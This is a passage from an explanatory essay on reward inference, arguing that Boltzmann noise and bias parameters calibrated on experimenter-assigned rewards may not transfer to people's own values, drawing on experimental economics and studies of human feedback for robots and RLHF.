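# Why rationality models calibrated on assigned rewards may not transfer to people's own values

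## Noise, bias and assigned rewards in reward inference

Reward inference uses a person's behaviour or answers to questions to estimate what they want. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence use it because people find it hard to write down in full what they want a machine to do, but their behaviour reveals a lot about it. The estimate is a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. When the evidence is demonstrated behaviour, such as a route driven to work, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning.

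Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. Suppose a man who works on the third floor takes the lift on seven mornings out of ten and the stairs on the other three. An observer who thinks he has one steady preference and sometimes slips will conclude that the lift is better for him. Another observer may think he is short-sighted. Suppose the climb takes 2 units of effort now and brings him 3 units of health later, so the stairs are better for him by 1. If he counts later benefits at only 0.4 of their worth when he chooses, the health benefit shrinks to 1.2, the lift looks better by 0.8, and he mostly takes it. The two observers have seen the same behaviour, but they would disagree about whether a building manager who wanted to help him should keep the lift running or lock it.

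They disagree because they hold different rationality models. A rationality model is an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their choices, including random noise and systematic bias. Every method of reward inference needs one.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out reward inference in a general form. They treat any piece of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the switch is evidence that stopping was better for the person than whatever the robot was about to do. To get from reward to choice they use the Boltzmann rule, which is also widespread in psychology and economics:

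P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have taken. The probability of choosing c is thus proportional to exp(β r(c)). The number β is the noise parameter, and it measures how reliably the person picks better options. With only two options, a and b, the rule reduces to

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(a) − r(b)]))

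so that only the difference between the two rewards matters. Let a be better than b by 1. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin and picks a half the time. At β = 1 the person picks a about 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. As β grows without limit the mistakes disappear.

Jeon and colleagues give one justification for the exponential in the Boltzmann rule. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the greatest entropy, which means roughly that it adds the fewest assumptions to what the observer knows. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

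The observer infers rewards from choices using Bayes' theorem. This means multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that the rule gives the observed choice under it, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the observer of the man at the lift starts with even odds between "the lift is better by 1" and "the stairs are better by 1", and sees him ride once. The probability of the lift hypothesis rises to 73% if the observer assumes β = 1, and to 95% if the observer assumes β = 3. At β = 0 it stays at 50%, because a random choice carries no information about what he wants.

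A further parameter sets the strength of a systematic error, or bias. For the short-sighted man, it is the 0.4 by which he multiplies later benefits before the Boltzmann rule applies. With β = 1, he takes the lift on 69% of mornings. But a clear-sighted man with β = 1, for whom the lift is actually better by 0.8, also takes it on 69% of mornings, and observing more mornings at the same lift cannot distinguish the two men. Noise raises a similar difficulty, because β and the reward difference appear in the two-option formula only as a product. The noise and bias parameters therefore have to come from something other than these choices.

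### Induced values

If an investigator already knew the reward function, they could instead infer people's noise and bias from their choices. Economists had developed a method for assigning rewards decades earlier, for a different purpose.

Testing theories of markets requires control over what the traders want. People's own valuations influence how they buy and sell, and a researcher cannot observe those valuations directly, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Foundations of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2002). The economist Edward Chamberlin suggested a way around this in 1948, and Vernon Smith used it in a market experiment published in 1962. Smith gave each seller one unit of a fictitious good and a private number v, and the seller earned the sale price minus v. Each buyer got a private number w and earned w minus the price paid. Because Smith had chosen all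 the numbers, he could calculate the price at which supply would equal demand, which was $2.00 in one of the experiments. The prices that people agreed on were close to the calculated price.

Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, turned the practice into what he called induced-value theory. The experimenter promises a buyer R(q) dollars for acquiring q units at price p, so the buyer earns R(q) − pq. Suppose the first unit brings 5 dollars, the second 3 and the third 1, and the price is 2. Buying two units earns 4 dollars, and buying the third would lose a dollar. A buyer who is desperate for money and a buyer who barely cares about it should both stop at two. The experimenter needs to know only that each prefers more money to less, not how much either of them likes it.

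That requirement goes by the name of nonsatiation. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980), Smith stated it for a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much of the reward they yield: the person always takes the larger. Two further conditions belong to Smith's fuller statement of 1982, which Harrison (1994) restates in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*. Saliency requires that payment depend on what the participant does, so a fee for turning up does not count. Dominance requires that the payment outweigh the participant's other motives, such as the bother of thinking. If working out the best answer costs someone 10 cents' worth of effort and earns only 5 cents more than a careless answer, carelessness is the sensible policy, and an experimenter who scores it as a mistake has misread the participant. (Smith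 credited saliency and dominance to Louis Wilde, according to Cox and Sadiraj, in *Incentives*.)

Harrison's own experiment gives an idea of how much these conditions can matter. He used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people pick a combination that expected utility theory rules out, whatever their taste for risk. Seven of twenty students picked such a combination when the prizes were imaginary, and three of twenty did when the prizes were real. When Harrison paid in tickets for a final cash lottery, which was meant to remove the influence of attitudes to risk, one of twenty did. The groups are tiny, and Harrison concedes that the last drop is not statistically significant. Still, a bias parameter fitted to the students with imaginary prizes would have been quite different from one fitted to the others.

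Calibration means fitting a model's noise and bias parameters to people's behaviour under an assigned reward, which is a reward function that the experimenter gives participants to pursue. Assigned rewards are useful for reward inference because they let experimenters measure mistakes. Normally, nobody can tell whether a person chose wrongly without first knowing what that person wants. But if the experimenter tells a participant that a third unit is worth $1 and the participant buys it for $2, the experimenter can record a $1 mistake. With enough participants and decisions, standard statistical methods can estimate a noise parameter and as many bias parameters as the data support.

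Nonsatiation in Smith's theory guarantees that everyone prefers ten dollars to nine, but it doesn't specify how much more ten is worth to a given person. The Boltzmann rule depends on the size of that difference, so a β fitted to dollar payoffs combines how carefully a participant chooses with how much a dollar matters to them.

### Values that nobody assigned

A person's own values are what they care about apart from the experiment. Economists call these values homegrown, as opposed to the induced values that an experimenter assigns. In Smith's auction experiments, each bidder received a random number as their private value for the item, and the winner earned that number minus the price. Someone bidding for a painting at a real auction is given no such number and must work out what the painting is worth to them, possibly under time pressure. They may get it wrong without ever finding out.

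In his 1980 chapter, Smith assumed that participants attach their own value to the process of deciding, to the result and to what others receive. He wrote that the net value of an action to a participant is strictly speaking indeterminate, because the experimenter does not observe these private values. He thought good design could usually solve the problem. Gneezy, in *Experimental methods*, is less sure. He argues that when the aim is to measure preferences, induced values can misrepresent the tendencies under study, because the experimenter adds new motives to those participants already have, and the standard theory largely ignores how the two interact.

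Bargaining experiments show how a poorly assigned reward can distort a calibrated parameter. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, both get nothing, so a player who wanted only money would accept any positive offer. Cox and Sadiraj cite a survey of 37 studies in which responders turned down about 16% of offers. An analyst who took money to be the reward would count those refusals as errors and fit a lower β, or invent a bias to account for them. But many of the responders probably refused on purpose because they found the deal unfair. The analyst would then be treating an error in the assigned reward as a fact about the responders' rationality.

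With these terms in place, the argument against carrying calibrated parameters over to people's own values runs as follows.

1. An investigator fits noise and bias parameters to the behaviour of people who pursue an assigned reward.
2. The investigator then uses those parameters to interpret other choices, in which people pursue their own values, and so to infer what those values are.
3. This is sound only if the link from value to choice is the same in both settings.
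4. People's own values can be unclear to them, can be subject to motivated reasoning, can conflict with one another, and can change. A simple assigned reward has none of these features.
5. Each of these features could alter the link from value to choice. There is therefore reason to doubt that the fitted parameters describe people who pursue their own values.

The man at the lift may not know how much he cares about being fit. His changes of mind may then reflect preference noise, which is variation in the value he acts on. A model with a calibrated β would treat them as response noise, which is error in acting on a settled value. He would also rather not think himself lazy, which can lead to motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning bent towards a conclusion one would like to be true. A participant whose card reads "5 dollars" has little reason to dispute that value. The man may want both to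 be fit and to arrive at his desk without sweating, with no fixed trade-off between the two. He may also come to enjoy the stairs after a month of climbing them, whereas the reward on the card stays the same until the experimenter changes it.

Premise 3 is a little too strict. An investigator who knew the size and direction of a difference between the settings could correct for it, and small differences may do no harm. Premise 4 describes how laboratory studies tend to be designed, but they could be designed differently. An experimenter can assign a reward that shifts halfway through, or one that participants must discover. But it is hard to assign participants a stake in the conclusion, or the experience of finding out what they want.

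People are also not necessarily less rational about their own values than about assigned ones. Gneezy reports an experiment by Enke and colleagues (2023) on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. About 20% of participants solved it when the rule concerned cards and colours, and about 60% when it concerned the drinking age in a bar. The size of the payment, which went up to several months' salary, made no significant difference. The experimenters fixed the right answer in advance in both versions, so this is not a comparison of assigned values with people's own. But people mostly pursue their own values in familiar surroundings, so error rates from an unfamiliar, abstract task could easily make them look less rational than they are.

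### A modest claim and a strong one

The argument supports the modest claim that the transfer of parameters from assigned rewards to people's own values is an assumption that needs testing and may fail. It also supports the much stronger claim that the assumption does fail, by enough to mislead anyone who relies on it.

Smith's own treatment of laboratory evidence helps to distinguish them. He used the term "parallelism" for the principle that results tested in the laboratory also hold outside it when other relevant conditions are similar. He added that only empirical work can determine how far a behavioural regularity holds across environments. He also said that critics who call experiments unrealistic are engaging in "pure speculation" unless they can point to field data suggesting that behaviour differs. By that standard, the strong claim needs data, and the four features of premise 4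 do not provide any by themselves.

The modest claim, that the two settings differ because the experimenter tells the participant what to value, still holds. The success of Smith's markets cannot substitute for testing it. Cox and Sadiraj report that in double auctions, where buyers and sellers call out prices freely, traders with induced values capture close to 100% of the possible gains within a few rounds. This finding is about a market institution, whereas reward inference has to model the individual's errors. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted that Smith designed his original experiments mainly to analyse market outcomes, while psychologists were more interested in the individual. P. J. Healy, an economist who teaches these methods, asks in his lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods* who bears the burden of proof on parallelism. He thinks experimenters cannot guarantee it, but that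 their results are worth considering in the field.

Testing the strong claim directly would mean fitting the parameters twice for the same people, once under an assigned reward and once under their own values, and comparing the results. The second fit requires knowing what those people value, and investigators turned to assigned rewards because they did not know that. Most of the available evidence is therefore indirect. It concerns how people behave when their values are unclear, contested or changing, and whether the resulting errors look like the ones a calibrated model allows for.

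## How rationality parameters are calibrated on assigned rewards

Most researchers who use the Boltzmann rule for reward inference never measure β. They leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or they pick one value for every kind of behaviour. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, thought this was risky because some ways of showing a machine what one wants are much harder than others. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick makes mistakes they would not make when picking the better of two recordings. The paper therefore proposes measuring β separately for each kind of feedback, using rewards that the experimenter assigns.

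### From a known reward to an unknown one

The calibration has four steps.

1. The experimenter shows a participant a reward function, for instance a list of the points for stepping on each colour of tile.
2. The participant gives feedback that fits this reward. It may be a demonstration (steering so as to earn points), a comparison (picking the better of two paths) or a stop (choosing where a robot should halt along its planned path).
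3. The experimenter finds the β under which the Boltzmann rule makes this feedback most probable.
4. The experimenter keeps that β, collects new feedback about a reward that the algorithm does not know, and infers that reward with Bayes' theorem.

The kinds of feedback differ in the options they offer. A comparison offers two, and choosing where to stop on a 25-step path offers 26, counting the start. A demonstration is a series of choices, one at each step, and the reward for each move has to include what the person can expect to collect afterwards.

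In symbols, the third step is

β̂ = arg max over β of Σᵢ [ β r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β r′(c)) ]

where r′ is the calibration reward, cᵢ is the participant's i-th choice, and the inner sum runs over the options c open to the participant at that point. Comparisons give a simple special case. If the better path is always better by d, and the participant picks it in a share p of the comparisons, the formula reduces to

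β̂ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d

With d = 1, β̂ is about 1.4 for a participant who gets 8 out of 10 right and about 2.2 for one who gets 9 right. For 10 out of 10 the estimate is infinite, so a short calibration cannot distinguish a very careful participant from a perfect one.

Ghosal and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated people who obeyed the Boltzmann rule exactly. Four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each, were enough to recover β with an average error of about 0.05 or 0.06. Inference with the fitted β then worked almost as well as inference with the true one. It also worked much better than inference with β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy. (Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, for reasons that the next section explains.)

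### Seven people on a coloured grid

Real people might not obey the Boltzmann rule, so Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small user study. Seven people, aged 21 to 58, moved a marker around a grid of 100 tiles in four colours. Each reward function set how many points a step on each colour was worth, and reaching the goal in the corner earned another 250. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions.

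The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. The game ran at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player pressed nothing. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each path were on each colour.

The researchers set one of the five rewards aside, fitted β to the data from the other four, and used the fitted β to infer the fifth. Repeating this for every reward and every person gave 35 trials. For demonstrations, the fitted β led to better inferences than β = 1 (p = 0.02). The advantage was clearer when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because an algorithm that accounts for noise in demonstrations can request comparisons instead. For comparisons alone, there was no significant difference (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. The researchers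 studied stops only in simulation. All 35 trials came from seven people, so they are weaker evidence than 35 trials from different people would be.

The study tests transfer from one assigned reward to another. The algorithm was not given the fifth reward, but the participant read it off the screen, just like the other four. The grid, colours and controls also stayed the same. The study therefore gives some reason to think that a person's β under one assigned reward will also hold under another. It gives no evidence about whether the same β describes how that person chooses a flat or a career.

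Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume one can "incept" a calibration reward into a person's head. They cite an earlier driving-simulator study by Schrum and colleagues as a case where this type of calibration worked well, but they expect it to be difficult in other settings. They say they chose the method for its simplicity rather than for practical use, since they mainly wanted to find out how much a good value of β matters.

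The payment scheme is a further weakness because it did not meet Smith's saliency condition. The seven participants earned 20 dollars an hour, and at least 15 dollars in total, whatever their score. By Smith's standard, the experimenters did not induce the reward function they asked participants to follow. The calibration therefore relies on participants trying to score well because a researcher asked them to. Most people probably do, and seeing a score on the screen helps.

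### Simulated people with known biases

A person with a systematic bias does not obey the Boltzmann rule for any β. An investigator can still fit a β to such a person and hope that it accounts for the bias. To test when this works, Ghosal and colleagues programmed biases into simulated agents. Short-sighted agents discounted future rewards too steeply, optimistic agents overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and a third type gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. Each agent then applied the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1, to its distorted view of the options.

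The fitted β was nearly the same across reward functions for short-sighted agents but varied more for optimistic agents. A β fitted to optimistic agents under one assigned reward was therefore less useful for predicting their behaviour under another.

The formula for optimism suggests why. The agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(τ × value) and rescales, where τ is the strength of the optimism. With τ = 1 and a 10% chance of landing on a better tile, the agent acts as if the chance were 23% if that tile is better by 1, and 69% if it is better by 3. The distortion depends on the rewards, so changing the reward function changes how irrational the agent looks, even though τ stays the same. An investigator could therefore have carried over a fitted τ, but not a fitted β.

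Fitting β improved inference for several biases. In one simulation, the agents were both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments. A robot acting on the inferred reward would lose 37% of the achievable gain over random behaviour with β = 1, 11% with a fitted β and 5% with a perfect model of the biases. The last two figures were within each other's margins of error. When the bias was optimism, a fitted β did no better than β = 1.

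Even if calibration gives the same β on several assigned rewards, the reward inferred with that β can still be wrong. When short-sightedness was extreme, the fitted β barely changed from one reward to another, and the Boltzmann rule described the behaviour closely. Yet the inferred reward was worse than the one obtained from a correct model of the bias, because nearly all the candidate reward functions predicted the behaviour about equally well.

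Real people may not have biases of exactly the forms simulated here, but the simulations show that transfer can fail even between two assigned rewards on the same grid.

### The same people in three tasks

*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein et al., 2022) reports a much larger test from psychology, in which 291 people aged 8 to 30 completed three learning tasks in one session. The experimenters decided what counted as success in all three.

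- In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct choice paid off 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time.
- In the box task, one of two boxes yielded a gold coin 75% of the time and the other never did. The good box changed without warning.
- In the button task, participants learned which of three buttons went with each picture. The feedback was always accurate, but there could be up to five pictures to remember.

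The researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model to each task. In such a model, a person keeps an estimate of how good each option is and revises it after every outcome. The learning rate sets the size of the revision. If the estimate is 0.5 and the outcome is worth 1, a learning rate of 0.2 moves the estimate to 0.6. A noise parameter sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher estimate, much as β does.

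The values differed widely between tasks. The average learning rate after good outcomes was 0.22 for butterflies, 0.77 for boxes and 0.07 for buttons. Average decision noise, where higher means more random, was 0.095 for butterflies and 0.33 for boxes. The task affected these values more than differences between participants did. Using the average noise value from the box task to interpret the same participants' choices among butterflies would have overstated their noise by a factor of more than three.

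The ranking of people may carry over between tasks even if the parameter values don't. The table shows how well a parameter in one task predicted the same parameter in another, after controlling for age. The scale is standardised, so 0.28 means that someone one standard deviation noisier than average in one task was, on average, 0.28 standard deviations noisier than average in the other.

| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
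|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28* | 0.19* | 0.039 |
| Learning rate after good outcomes | 0.13* | 0.23* | −0.073 |
| Learning rate after bad outcomes | not fitted | not fitted | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | not fitted | 0.097 | not fitted |

\* p < 0.05

Noise carried over partly, and only between tasks with similar designs. Eckstein and colleagues conclude in their abstract that learning rates did not generalise, which slightly overstates their results. The learning rate after good outcomes carried over about as well as noise did, but the rate after bad outcomes did not. If anything, people with a high rate after bad outcomes in the box task had a low one in the button task (p = 0.058). This rate also changed with age in opposite directions in the two tasks.

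Poor measurement could have produced weak correlations like these. To check, the researchers simulated participants who used identical parameters in all three tasks and analyzed their data in the same way. In the simulated data, every parameter predicted its counterpart in the other tasks. With two exceptions, the correlations were significantly lower among real participants than among simulated ones.

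The more likely explanation is that people adapt to the task. An incorrect button was always incorrect, so it made sense to learn a lot from each failure. It made sense to learn less from an empty box, which might still be the right one. Some of the high noise in the box task may also have been deliberate, because a player who never tries the other box will be slow to notice that the coin has moved. An apparently fixed trait would then be partly a sensible response to the experiment, and there is no reason for that response to stay the same outside it.

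These were learning tasks, which differ from inferring someone's reward function. The result is still evidence against treating a noise parameter as a property of a person. If the parameter shifts this much between three computer games with assigned rewards, an investigator needs some evidence that it transfers before applying it to decisions unlike those in the games.

### Choosing the model before fitting the parameter

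The value of β also depends on which feature of the options the investigator thinks people are responding to. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) used an assigned reward to test two candidates for that feature.

To teach the reward, the researchers had participants steer a delivery van around a grid where an ordinary road tile cost $1 and a brick one cost $2. Coins added $1, roadblocks subtracted $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Participants played practice maps that introduced one or two of these rules at a time, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths and took a quiz on the rules. The researchers discarded data from people who did badly on the quiz or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

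In the first model, people prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the reward collected along the way. In the second, they prefer the path with the lower regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose the van starts five steps from its goal and its only reward is −1 per step. One path takes two steps towards the goal, and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so people in the first model are equally likely to choose either path. But the first path can still finish with a total reward of −5, the best possible, while the second can finish with −9 at best. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so people in the second model with β = 1 pick the first path 98% of the time.

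Knox and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could calculate both quantities for every path and fit a scale factor to each model, which plays the role of β. They scored the models by their average error on comparisons not used in the fitting. Lower scores are better, and guessing scores 0.69. The partial return model scored 0.62, which means it gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 54%. The regret model scored 0.57, or about 57%. Both improvements over guessing are modest, but the regret model also tended to recover better reward functions from small sets of answers.

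As with the refused offers in the ultimatum game, a fitted β can be low for reasons other than carelessness. Participants who look ahead will sometimes reject a path that picks up a coin now but leads away from the goal, and an investigator who assumes they judge paths by partial return will count those answers as mistakes.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to answer in ways that fit a chosen model. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a system learns a reward function from people's comparisons and then trains on it. All participants again learned the assigned reward first, and the researchers aimed to leave it unchanged.

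The first intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret next to it, with 39 to 43 people per condition. Answers moved towards whichever quantity was displayed (p < 0.01 for both). The second trained people, ten per condition, to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them feedback on practice answers. This also worked for both models. When the researchers trained people on the delivery task and then tested them on a new spaceship game, only the training in partial return carried over. They suspect that calculating regret had tired people out.

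The third intervention changed only the wording of the question. Control participants saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes significantly shifted people towards its target model (p < 0.05). In a later version with random events, a question meant to steer people towards one model moved them significantly towards a different one.

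These experiments held the assigned reward fixed and changed how people's choices depended on it by altering a screen or a sentence, so a calibrated parameter depends partly on the interface used to calibrate it. If training can make people answer in a predictable way, though, an investigator might train them on an assigned reward and then ask about their own values in the same format. The spaceship result offers some support for this, at least for the simpler model, but the reward in that experiment was also assigned, so it doesn't show that the training carries over to people's own values.

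### Boredom, curiosity and misunderstanding

All of these procedures assume that participants adopt the reward they are given, but many apparently don't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped 19 of the 49 people in their training experiment and 33 of the 60 in their wording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. Some had presumably misunderstood the rules, and others may have been clicking through for a fixed fee.

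When participants like these stay in the data, their behaviour usually lowers the estimated β. Suppose a participant understands the reward and has a β of 3. When two options differ in reward by 1, she picks the better one 95% of the time. If boredom makes her answer at random on a fifth of the questions, her success rate falls to 86%, and fitting the Boltzmann rule gives a β of 1.8. If the options had differed by 3, the same boredom would have led to an estimate of 0.7. Both estimates are too low, and they differ from each other even though her β when she is paying attention is 3 in both cases.

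Curiosity works differently, because a curious participant is pursuing something. Suppose the same woman is attentive this time, but on a quarter of the questions the worse option leads somewhere she has not seen before, which is worth 1.5 to her. On those questions she prefers the worse option by 0.5 and picks the one the experimenter calls better only 18% of the time. Her overall success rate drops to 76% and the fitted β to about 1.2. She made few mistakes judged by her own preferences, but the experimenter assumed she cared only about points and so counted her interest in new places as error.

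Participants who misunderstand the game can make consistent errors. The quiz for the delivery game asked whether hitting a roadblock is ever a good choice. It sometimes is, because a detour can reduce the reward by more. A participant who believes it never is will always take the detour. She is acting reliably on a slightly different reward function, but a model with only a noise parameter can only treat her errors as noise.

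None of these experiments measured boredom or curiosity directly, so the size of their effect on β is unknown. Eckstein and colleagues found that in all three of their tasks, people with high fitted noise also tended to miss more trials and respond more slowly. This is only a correlation, and people who found the tasks hard may have lost interest as a result. But we would also expect this pattern if part of the fitted noise came from people who weren't really trying.

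Other motives can raise β as well as lower it. A participant who enjoys winning may work harder for points than at anything in her own life. If a bright colour attracts her and also carries the most points, she will look more careful than she is.

One partial remedy is to add a parameter for the share of answers that are purely random, as Knox and colleagues do in a version of their models. Fitting it alongside β separates lapses of attention from errors of judgement, provided that the calibration includes some very easy questions, which only an inattentive person would get wrong. The extra parameter does not account for answers driven by curiosity or by a consistent misunderstanding.

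Discarding people who fail the checks is more common, and it changes whom the parameters describe. The wording experiment lost more than half its participants, leaving only people who had learned the rules and kept paying attention. A β fitted to them would probably be too high for the people who were dropped. These checks also can't be applied to people's own values. An experimenter can quiz participants about the price of a brick road because the experimenter set the price, but cannot mark a person's answers about how much health matters to them compared with comfort. An investigator who wants to infer that trade-off has to keep everyone's answers, including those of people who have not thought about it.

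## What a wrong noise parameter does to the inferred reward

Suppose the participants in a calibration understand the assigned reward, care about it and never get bored, and the investigator's noise parameter describes their mistakes exactly. The parameter can still be wrong for their choices about their own lives, because those choices also require them to work out what each option is worth to them.

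### Response noise and preference noise

*Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) argues that a good model of choice needs both response noise (slips in acting on a value, such as overlooking a detail) and preference noise (shifts in the value itself, such as when a person's mood changes). A model with only response noise predicts that people will pick a plainly inferior option much more often than they do, while a model with only preference noise predicts that they never will, although they occasionally do.

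Let Δ be the true difference in value between the better of two options and the worse. On any one occasion the person acts on Δ + η + ε. Here η is preference noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and ε is response noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. She picks the better option whenever the sum is above zero. If the two kinds of noise are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, their variances add, and

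P(better option) = P(η + ε > −Δ) = Φ(Δ / √(σ² + τ²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The Boltzmann rule gives a curve of nearly the same shape, with a larger β corresponding to less total noise.

When a participant fully adopts an assigned reward, she has no doubt about its value, so τ = 0 and calibration recovers σ alone. With Δ = 1 and σ = 1, she picks the better option 84% of the time. If she then chooses between two things that matter to her, again with Δ = 1, but her sense of their value varies with τ = 2, she picks the better option 67% of the time. She is no more careless than before, so σ is still 1, and an investigator who carried over the calibrated σ would expect 84%.

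The formula assumes that she has a true value, that her momentary views scatter evenly around it, and that she forms a new view each time she chooses.

### Mistakes that last

People often form a view once and keep it. A woman may overrate gardens because she had a happy childhood in one, and do so at every flat she visits. In the formula, η then has one fixed value for her. With Δ = 1 and τ = 2, about 31% of people would settle on a view that ranks the worse option higher, and watching them for longer would make an observer more certain of that wrong ranking.

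Valuation errors that change from one choice to the next make people less consistent, but lasting errors can make them more consistent. Suppose an investigator offers people the same pair of options twice, with σ = 1 and Δ = 1. People who know exactly what the options are worth to them choose the same option both times in about 73% of cases. With τ = 2, the figure falls to about 56% if people's errors change between the two occasions. It rises to about 82% if the errors last, because they often make the two options look further apart than they are. An investigator who took consistency as a sign of rationality would therefore give the highest β to the people with lasting errors.

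Real preferences probably fall somewhere between these cases. Bhatia and Loomes cite experiments by Michael Birnbaum suggesting that a person's preferences resemble those they had a little earlier. Birnbaum proposed that preferences drift gradually. If they do, repeating a question within the same session would miss much of the preference noise.

### Noise that passes for an attitude to risk

Preference noise can also look like a bias. In one of Bhatia and Loomes's examples, a person chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. She values x dollars at x to the power α, so an α below 1 makes her averse to risk. With α fixed at 0.9 and only response noise, she would take the gamble about 43% of the time. If α also varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4, its average is still 0.9, but she takes the gamble 53% of the time, and an observer going by her more frequent choice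 would think she liked risk.

The reason is an asymmetry. When α is 1.4, the gamble is ahead by 3.0 units of utility, and when α is 0.4, the sure $5 is ahead by only 0.6. Response noise rarely overturns the large difference but often overturns the small one. (One could reply that the gamble is worth more to her on average across her moods, in which case it is debatable whether the observer has made a mistake.)

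Bhatia and Loomes then simulated people with both kinds of noise and fitted a model that allowed only for response noise. The model made people who were risk-neutral on average look risk-averse, and very risk-averse people look less risk-averse than they were. Noise can also distort estimates of short-sightedness. A simulated person whose discount rate was constant within each choice but varied between choices took $5 now over $10 in a week 79% of the time, but only 48% of the time when both payments were three months later. Researchers usually read a reversal like this as a special weakness for immediate rewards, although 48% is close to an even split.

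These simulations show that such effects are possible, though Bhatia and Loomes admit that it is hard to say how large they are in practice. They also show that parameters can be recovered accurately when the fitted model includes both kinds of noise. But calibrating on an assigned reward removes most of the preference noise from the data, so an investigator has little chance of estimating it.

### Two misreadings of the same choices

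Suppose calibration shows that a woman picks the better option 95% of the time when the difference in reward is 1. The Boltzmann rule then gives β = ln 19, or about 2.94. She later chooses between two flats that differ only in that one has a garden. The garden is also worth 1 to her, but she picks that flat only 75% of the time, so the right β for these choices is ln 3, or about 1.10. (In the normal model, this corresponds to σ of about 0.61 and τ of about 1.35.) An investigator who uses 2.94 for the flats can go wrong in two ways, depending on what is already known.

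The investigator knows that the difference is 1 but not which flat she prefers, and starts with even odds. After she chooses the garden flat once, the investigator is 95% confident that she prefers it, but should be only 75% confident. A second such choice raises the confidence to 99.7% instead of 90%. Every choice counts for about 2.7 times as much evidence as it should.

If the size of the difference is also unknown, the investigator can estimate it from how often she picks the garden. A rate of 75% means that β times the difference is 1.10. Dividing by the investigator's β of 2.94 gives a difference of 0.37, but the true difference is 1. The investigator concludes that she barely cares about gardens, when she actually cares quite a lot but is unsure how much.

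More data cannot fix this second error, because choices identify only the product of β and the reward difference. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne (2020), in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, found a similar problem in more elaborate models of risky choice, categorisation and memory. The value and noise parameters were strongly correlated, which made it harder to detect differences between groups of people. One change that helped was letting the value parameters vary.

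### When the error matters

The shrunken estimate does harm when someone compares it with a cost measured on another scale. If one unit in the example is worth $100 a month in rent, a letting program that values the garden at $37 will reject a garden flat that costs $60 more, and the woman loses a flat that would have left her $40 better off. If the program had also inferred from her choices how much she minds paying rent, and the noise affected both estimates equally, it would have shrunk both by the same factor and the error would cancel.

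A wrong noise parameter can also reverse the inferred preference when a robot combines several types of feedback. Suppose a household robot is inferring which of two kitchen layouts a man prefers. In calibration, his comparisons were right 95% of the time and his demonstrations 75%. He now gives one comparison in favour of layout A and two demonstrations in favour of B. With the calibrated accuracies, the odds are 19 to 9 for A, a probability of 68%. If preference noise with τ = 1.35 affects each piece of feedback separately, his comparisons are right only 75% of the time. His demonstrations drop less, to 69%, because they were already noisy. The probability of A is then 38%, and the robot should choose B.

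A wrong β also affects when a system stops asking questions. With the wrong β, a system that acts as soon as it is 95% sure would stop after one answer from the woman choosing a flat, and it would be wrong a quarter of the time. With the right β, it would continue until one flat was three answers ahead, which would take between five and six questions on average, and it would be wrong about one time in 28.

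If preference noise lowers β for people's own values, the type of feedback that worked best in calibration may no longer be the best one. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations revealed more about the reward than comparisons at high β and less at low β, even when both had the same β. A very noisy demonstrator often picks something that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can force a choice between two informative options.

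The error is harmless if it scales every inferred difference by the same factor. Using 2.94 in place of 1.10 multiplies the differences by 0.37. If the garden ranked above the balcony before, it still does, and a plan that was best remains best.

But people know some of their values better than others. Suppose a woman has always had a garden and knows it is worth 1 to her, so she picks it 95% of the time. A shorter commute is worth 2, but she has never commuted, and her estimate of its value varies with τ = 4, so she picks it only 69% of the time. An investigator who uses β = 2.94 for both will infer that the garden is worth 1 and the shorter commute 0.27, which reverses their order. No single β would recover both values correctly.

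### Why overestimating β costs more

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why they found it worse to set β too high than too low.

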